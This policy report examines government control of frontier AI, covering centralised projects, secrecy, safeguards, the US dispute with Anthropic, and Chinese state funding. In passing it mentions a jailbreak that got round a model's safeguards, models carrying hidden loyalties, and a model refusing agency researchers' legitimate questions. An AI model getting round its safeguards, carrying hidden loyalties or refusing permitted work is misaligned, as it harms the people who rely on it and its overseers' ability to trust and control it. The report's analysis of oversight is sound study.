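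Forethought worries about company executives as much as presidents. It argues against having any single holder of the best AI, and thinks a centralised government project would make the danger worse. Nobody outside the project would have the skill to audit its systems, and no other developer would have models good enough to monitor them. Without competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to share its best capabilities. The government would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw could spread to every system it used.

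### What secrecy takes away

A project that hides its work from foreign spies will also hide it from outsiders at home. Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would increase the risks of both loss of control and concentration of power.

Outside testing is one of the things a classified project would lose. Developers miss faults in their own systems, or find them and decide to tolerate them. Outsiders can change what developers do. In a small example described by Remler, Chinese models began refusing harmful biology questions again after public tests. Nobody outside a classified project could run such tests or publish the results.

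Whistleblowing becomes harder too. One former researcher told the Harrises that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. A classified project could intimidate staff more easily than a private laboratory can, since an employee who takes secrets to a newspaper risks prison. Automation makes the problem worse by leaving fewer employees who could object.

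Secrecy also leaves the public without warning. Legislators cannot regulate a capability they don't know about, and hospitals or power companies cannot prepare for attacks that use it. Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose the capabilities of models they use only internally, because those models may be building their successors. Where full publication would be dangerous, it wants them to give the information to auditors, expert bodies and legislators from every major party.

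### The case for a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs two reasons that Aschenbrenner also gives for a national project, better security and less pressure to race, against the dangers of centralisation. A single project has fewer systems to defend, whereas a thief with several companies to target needs to breach only the least secure.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that one project could set a single standard for when to pause. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was outpacing it.

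Forethought thinks these advantages are smaller than they look. Regulation could reduce racing between Western companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because firms scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. If pooling America's chips lengthened its lead, the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But China might pool its own chips in response, and it would be politically hard to stop a project meant to beat China.

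The security argument is also uncertain. A single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they would also be more valuable, so China would try harder and sooner to get them. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, the thief the Harrises fear most.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. It says it is very unsure, and that no one should be confident of the opposite.

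### Seven safeguards, and which survive classification

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to make a centralised US government AGI project safer if one happens. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. The last column of the table covers how each safeguard would fare if the project were classified.

| Safeguard | What it would do | In a classified project |
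|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Bring dangerous findings to leaders quickly and let staff challenge decisions | Reports still reach leaders; dissenters can appeal only to people with clearance |
| Pause rules | Let technical staff stop a training run, and require evidence of safety before it resumes | Mostly intact, since insiders operate them |
| Oversight board | Give civilian technical experts the legal power to block risky steps | Depends on members getting clearances and full access |
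| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and separately estimate the chance of catastrophe | Intact inside; the public gets redacted findings |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises | Intact, since this work is normally secret |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check an international agreement on AI | Can sit outside the core project, with lower clearances and foreign partners |
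| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI gets over AI development, and how far it speeds it up | Intact if the board can see how the project uses its models |

The pause rules are the most detailed. Any technical staff member who saw imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated contact, as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The teams would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally, and whenever it gained new permissions. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for very advanced systems, so she expects strict rules to cause delays.

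Secrecy would barely damage these procedures, and urgent warnings may even travel better inside a classified system. She points to CRITIC, the channel that carries critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The whistleblower protections are much weaker. The US Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use official dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but AI risks are often hard to specify before they occur. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to cover dissent channels explicitly, and she cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A better law would help employees who report to an inspector or to Congress,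 but it still wouldn't let anyone publish classified evidence.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting the project's oversight board from independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and she wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. The Manhattan Project consulted a panel of four physicists, but their advice was not binding. A board with binding powers could stop a training run, but its members might not be able to tell the public why. The executive branch also grants security clearances, so a president could obstruct the board's members.

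Most of the seven safeguards are designed to prevent an accident by getting bad news to leaders who presumably want to hear it. They would do much less if the leader were the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside the scope of her study, though she says the project should plan for a power grab by insiders. The safeguards most useful against a president are a board with powers from Congress and an inspector general who reports to it. Both depend on people outside the executive branch knowing what the project is doing.

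### Where protection and oversight conflict

Some precautions hinder both foreign spies and disloyal directors. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used in developing a model, that no single team control the whole process, and that staff regularly check the weights for tampering. Security against insiders has to apply to the most senior of them, but a company or government that wants only to stop China may exempt them.

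Protecting against a rival state first conflicts with protecting against the government in charge over who may know about the project and use its systems. Restricting access leaves fewer people for a foreign service to recruit, but also fewer who can notice an abuse. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups and monitoring how each group uses them. Giving these capabilities to a single actor creates the greatest risk of a coup, while giving them to the public helps terrorists and rival states.

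The two sides would use the same system's hacking capabilities differently. The Harrises want the government to put new capabilities into offensive operations quickly, to gain time against China. Forethought wants the best cyber capabilities to go first to the people who defend critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Waiting for outside approval could make the United States miss an opportunity, but acting without it would let a few officials practice using powerful cyber weapons unmonitored.

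If Chinese spies have already penetrated the laboratories, as the Harrises claim, that is a strong reason to protect the weights but a weak reason to hide the project's existence or general capabilities, because Beijing would probably learn of them anyway. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress while Soviet spies inside it passed its secrets to Moscow. Even so, detailed evaluations can reveal methods and weaknesses that a rival doesn't yet know, and news of a breakthrough might provoke it to sabotage the project.

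It therefore makes sense to protect the weights and training methods much more tightly than information about what a system can do and who uses it. A few dozen legislators and auditors who read capability reports would add little risk of theft to a project where hundreds of employees already have far greater access.

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release and to give government agencies any classified findings within 96 hours. A government could do the same for its own programme by publishing a summary and giving the full assessment to legislators from all major parties. It would then have to tell its political opponents what its most powerful systems can do, and a government planning to misuse those systems would be the least willing to accept that requirement.

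## How the United States government steers frontier AI

How much a government could do with frontier AI depends on how much control it has over the developers. Federal officials influence American developers by funding research, buying models, testing some of them and restricting who may use them. In 2026 they also used national security law against Anthropic twice. Those two cases are the best evidence so far of what the government can make a developer do.

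### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, where researchers could train models for particular sciences and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. The department had to pick at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The order provided no funding, but in December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the work.

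The computing power is more impressive than the budget. The Department of Energy is building a supercomputer called Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. It is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each does the work of two or three H100s, Solstice will be equivalent to 200,000 to 300,000 H100s. That is a large cluster, but only about 1 per cent of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho estimated for a full national project, and scientists in many fields will want time on it.

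The order doesn't require the department to build a general-purpose frontier model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and about 20 other organisations signed agreements to work with the mission, so the laboratories can turn to the companies for general models. The mission gives the government a place where it could one day train a large model, but it doesn't supply the research team to do so.

### Buying models for the armed forces

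The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, uses commercial frontier models in classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for its staff. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department is too small a customer to decide what the industry builds, since even the full $800 million would be about 0.1 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

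The US government gets less from frontier models than some private customers do. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and says he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the models to his email. The time difference is one person's estimate, but the missing features do limit what a government can do with a model it has bought.

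### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office whose tests of Chinese models Remler relies on. It also tests American models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot block a release.

An executive order created a second route in June 2026. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order asked companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners get them. This route is also voluntary, and the National Security Agency runs the tests, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). OpenAI has said it supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, so it isn't settled which agency should run the tests.

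The choice of agency matters because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If it sees a model a month early, it can warn the owners of vulnerable software or look for weaknesses to exploit before anyone fixes them, whereas CAISI has no offensive use for what it learns.

Government testing doesn't guarantee that a model can stay on the market. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, US agencies, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms helped test its safeguards. They and Anthropic's own testers spent thousands of hours on this work, according to the company's account in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Within about a week of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off many of the model's users.

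### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's conflict with Washington had started months earlier, over a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

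In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

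Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

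Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. He never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether that law can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects.

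The government's leverage came mostly from its contractors. Any large firm that sold to the Pentagon had a reason to stop using Claude. Anthropic's own agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

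### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won only one of the cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" who might compromise a national security system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate what the government buys |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required, in the view of two judges out of three |
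| Decided by | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation lawful; exclusion from defence contracts stands |

The government's only justification in the California case was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the department installed it, but they later withdrew most of that argument. Their remaining argument was that they no longer trusted a company that criticised them in the press. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also noted that the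 department may choose any AI supplier.

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it was reasonable because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the judges saw a risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company cannot change the model afterwards. They also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

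The evidence of refusals is thin. It concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The underlying worry that a model might decline an order halfway through a military operation is more reasonable, because a developer's training can make that more or less likely.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the government to buy another model or keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for the armed forces. It can't justify telling those contractors not to use Claude for unrelated work, which is the part of the government's action that the California court struck down.

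The appeals ruling could have effects well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials can now use a law usually aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against an American firm whose terms get in their way. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

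### What the Pentagon got

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Vincent also quotes him as saying that it had been a mistake to depend on any single model, because the lead changes so often. Users of Maven, a military data system from the company Palantir, had moved to models from OpenAI and xAI, and Michael claimed they preferred the new models. He had a strong interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that several companies now make models good enough for the purpose.

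The department did not get Claude without restrictions, and it may have accepted similar restrictions from a competitor. In July OpenAI announced that its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast. The clauses may differ from Anthropic's in important ways, such as who decides whether a use is prohibited. But if the contracts work as OpenAI describes, the dispute was less about the limits than about a supplier claiming the right to insist on them.

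Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. Investors still put $81.3 billion into the company when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a flotation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with that much private capital can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller developer, or one that sold mainly to defence contractors, might have given in by the deadline.

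### The June order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was the public version, and Mythos, which lacks some of the safeguards, went only to selected users such as cyber defenders and biology researchers.

The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. Export law normally stops companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, but it also treats giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign users inside the country as well as users abroad, and it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic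 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Axios reported that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate its customers by nationality. An order about foreigners therefore led to the recall of a product that, by the company's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software also lost access, even if all their staff were American.

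The government seems to have acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique demonstrated, and that the technique uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It complained that officials had offered only spoken evidence, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have known something they didn't want to reveal. But if Anthropic's description is right, the government responded very strongly to an ordinary weakness.

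A person familiar with the discussions told CNN that officials had considered using the June executive order to ban foreign nationals from working on frontier AI models, but that the idea never reached a draft (Gold). The order the President signed relied on voluntary cooperation. Within ten days, the Commerce Department had imposed a version of the ban on one company without needing new legislation.

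The restriction was temporary, as The Cairo Review reports. By 1 December Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though nobody has published how serious the flaws were or how many were fixed. Whether Anthropic had to concede anything to get the June order lifted matters more than how long the order lasted, because export control starts to work like a licence to release if officials can demand changes to a model in return for market access.

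American law currently gives officials much more power to stop a developer than to make it provide a service. In February the government could not make Anthropic provide a service it objected to, even by threatening the company with ruin, but in June it made the company withdraw one almost immediately.

### The accord, the Force and a possible stake

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary and no court can enforce the promises, according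 to NDTV Profit's report on the ceremony. An outside auditor could still find problems a company would prefer to ignore, but the accord gives officials no vote on what the companies train.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and outside participants include the investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

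The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The White House can extend the Force's work or hand its functions to an agency. Its charter calls for ways to improve the federal response to incidents under existing law, and officials said it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The Force is currently a committee with very senior members. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it isn't a research laboratory, and the White House has disclosed no budget for it.

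Press reports have also described a proposal for OpenAI to give the government a 5 per cent stake. That would make Washington a part-owner of a leading developer for the first time, and its influence would depend on the terms of the stake. In 2025 the government took roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board. It also took a single "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no claim on profits but lets the President veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over model releases would give Washington more control than 5 per cent of the ordinary shares.

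Ownership would also create a conflict of interest. An administration that held shares in OpenAI would gain financially by approving an OpenAI model or restricting a competitor's. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, other developers would have reason to doubt that such decisions were about security.

### Ownership, direction or purchase

The midterm elections had changed little about this by December 2026, because the President's officials kept the powers they had used during the year. The Defense Department also has an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress ordered in the defence act for 2026. The committee must forecast progress towards artificial general intelligence and propose how the armed forces should evaluate, adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, at about the same time as the Force's. The law does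 not put the committee in charge of any laboratory or training run.

Anthropic gave a clearer sign of who sets the pace. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January. By his account, the delay was the company's own precaution. He wanted better protection for the weights and higher alignment standards first, and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

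The United States therefore buys frontier AI and sometimes restricts it, but it neither owns nor directs the work. On The Cairo Review's scale of control, it has reached visibility, mostly because developers consent to it. The June order was an early case of conditional permission, although it governed who could use a finished model and did not cover training.

The government may have more influence than its formal powers suggest. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other developers watched what happened and may now agree to things that nobody has ordered them to do. This influence would leave few public traces, but one would be if limits like OpenAI's quietly disappeared from defence contracts.

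A move to direct control would probably begin with powers that the government already has or has threatened to use. The clearest step would be a Defense Production Act order forcing a company to train or retrain a model for the government. Officials could also require a licence before a large training run, or make the NSA's voluntary tests mandatory before release. A Genesis Mission team with orders and money to train a general-purpose model on machines like Solstice would be another sign of direct control. If the Force's report leads to a permanent agency with any of these powers, the government will have gone from restricting finished models to deciding which ones companies may build.

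## How China and other states sponsor frontier AI

China's government finances AI companies far more directly than the US government does and has more ways to make them cooperate. Private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still train the country's best models. Most other governments have no leading developer at home and too few chips to train a frontier model, so they pay for data centres, subsidise national models or look for partners.

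### What Beijing has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, in the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The government wants to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, though that target depends heavily on what officials count as integration.

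In March 2026 China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides budgets and officials' priorities until 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reviews all 30 of the plan's references to AI. The planners want to secure domestic chips, computing centres, software and data, and then use AI to raise productivity across industry. In the previous plan they treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science. They also promise "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

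Chinese officials mostly measure progress by adoption. In October 2026 the industry ministry announced that over 30 per cent of large industrial companies were using AI and that Chinese firms had developed more than 400 humanoid robot models, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry also plans to go beyond adoption by supporting high-performance chips, basic algorithms and brain-inspired AI.

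### How much money the state provides

Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover investment in private AI companies, so they exclude the data centres that Alibaba and ByteDance fund from their own revenue. The gap in spending on AI infrastructure that year was closer to 3 to 1. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives expected spending of over $300 billion for US companies and nearly $100 billion for China.

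The Stanford comparison also misses a lot of state money. China's national and local governments invest through guidance funds, which channel public capital into industries that officials want to develop. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the funds' commitments over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). Nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. National fund managers often pass the money to regional funds or private venture capitalists, who choose the companies. In 2024, after most foreign investors had withdrawn, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds. An investment that looks private may therefore be state money invested by a private manager.

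These figures don't show that China outspends the United States on frontier models, because commitments aren't the same as spending and the funds also pay for chip factories, cars and robots. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, mostly to make chips and the equipment that produces them. The government's dedicated AI fund, set up in January 2025, has only 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Even if it had spent everything in its first year, on top of China's private total, the United States would still have been ahead by about 14 to 1.

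Local funds often come with commercial conditions. Guangzhou opened a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, but capped the city's own share at 35 per cent to attract private investors and set a minimum return of 4 per cent a year, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. The required return suggests that the city government is not in a desperate race for superintelligence.

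Nobody outside the government can say how much state money reaches the developers of general models. According to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a ministry official told reporters in October 2026 that the 60 billion yuan fund had backed a batch of good projects, but he gave no names or amounts. Companies disclose some of the investments. For example, the fund joined a 1.4 billion yuan deal for Kling, Kuaishou's AI video business, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).

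The Stanford figures are also going out of date quickly. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) puts funding for Chinese AI at more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first six months of 2026. That is over three times Stanford's figure for all of 2025, although the two sources probably count different things.

### Laboratories, computing power and chips

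China's state laboratories do a lot of AI research but have little computing power by frontier standards. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one of the main sites. The Wuhan AI Computing Center hosts Zidong Taichu, a model that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation developed with Huawei and a local institute. By September 2024 the centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion operations a second.

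An H100 delivers about one petaflop at the precision developers normally use for training. If the Wuhan figure refers to the same precision, the centre had the capacity of roughly 400 H100s. Planners expected the whole city to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, but hundreds of companies and research groups share that capacity. Solstice, the US Energy Department's planned supercomputer, will have several times the city's expected capacity in one machine.

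The state can do more for frontier developers by helping them get computing power. Beijing is building a network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, and local governments subsidise its use. In *Full Stack* (2025), RAND expects such support to help Chinese companies compete, but finds that officials have allocated chips wastefully and private firms still drive most of the progress. The Five-Year Plan also proposes large computing hubs whose capacity companies can lease, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment*.

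American export controls have given Chinese developers a reason to use domestic chips. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, and a team led by a Shenzhen institute has used them for post-training, which refines a model after it has learned general patterns. The state newspaper Global Times (2026) presents this as a major step, along with a new model that iFlytek says it developed entirely on domestic computing infrastructure. But refining an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one from scratch, and Chinese chips remain scarcer and less advanced than American ones.

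### How far Beijing controls the companies

DeepSeek is the best example of how the state can gain influence over a private developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside investors for years. In May 2026 he controlled 89.5 per cent of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. He then raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it his own. Other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only a state AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

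The state's few votes give officials a formal place in the company, and perhaps a better view of its work than other shareholders get, but don't let them overrule Liang. State-backed institutions also joined the larger round in October, but the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among its biggest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). DeepSeek is still much poorer than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised over $100 billion according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, so it has good reason to keep its state investors happy.

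Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, took investment from state-backed funds in several Chinese cities in 2025. Alibaba doesn't need public capital, but it has reason to avoid displeasing regulators. In 2021 the government fined it a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, and soon afterwards forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York stock exchange. Beijing can also decide who else may invest. In April 2026 it began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American money, according to a Fortune report relayed by the Indonesian news site JawaPos in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

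Analysts often infer that Beijing directs a company from the fact that it *could*. The table separates public evidence from conclusions that go beyond it.

| Form of support or control | What documents or press reports show | What analysts infer |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | Broad adoption goals and a brief reference to AGI | That leaders privately give AGI a much higher priority |
| Investment funds | The size of the funds and some of their deals | How much reaches general models, and with what instructions |
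| State laboratories | Research programmes and computing centres | That these laboratories are close to the frontier |
| Shares in DeepSeek | Voting rights for a state fund, according to press reports | That officials influence what DeepSeek trains or releases |
| Law and regulation | A duty to help the intelligence services, and registration and security reviews | That companies already hand over unreleased models |

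The inferences in the last column may be true, and a careful American planner who shares Remler's view of the Party might assume they are. But officials gain less from a power they hold in reserve than from a programme they run every day, because they may not know what to ask for until a company has built it.

### Is the Chinese state pursuing AGI?

Hannas and his co-authors believe that China's government shares DeepSeek's aim of building AGI and is funding routes to it that Western observers have mostly missed. In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The following year, researchers linked to Peking University set up an institute in the same zone to build a "social simulator", a virtual society that one developer says contains millions of people. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor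 crowd movements.

The researchers also expect the simulator to help them build AGI. They doubt that a system can become truly intelligent by learning from a fixed collection of text, so they want it to learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, an approach known as embodiment. They would build in values that keep its behaviour in line with the Party's priorities. In the AGI section of its 2025 funding guide, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, asks for simulated environments of much the same kind. This is the best evidence that the work is more than a local project.

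The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project for the Chinese Communist Party. It cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which researchers founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry.

Other analysts think Beijing cares much more about putting AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, with Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, among the exceptions. Most compete on efficiency, adoption and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing encourages it. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone of the new Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese companies had seven of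 the 28 highest-ranked language models that March.

The plan does call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. But the wording doesn't imply a deadline or confidence in one method, and the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general artificial intelligence". Luong explains that Chinese officials use the term for systems with broad abilities that raise productivity, whereas Americans usually use "AGI" to mean a machine that matches or exceeds people at everything.

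The ambiguity weakens much of the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI, because an institute with the term in its name might be trying to build a superhuman mind or a flexible factory robot. It doesn't refute the CSET case, since the researchers in Wuhan and Beijing describe ambitions well beyond factory automation. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that American commentators also often mistake Beijing's stated goals for China's achievements. Wuhan has announced a plan for AGI, but its best-known AI computing centre was far too small to train a frontier model.

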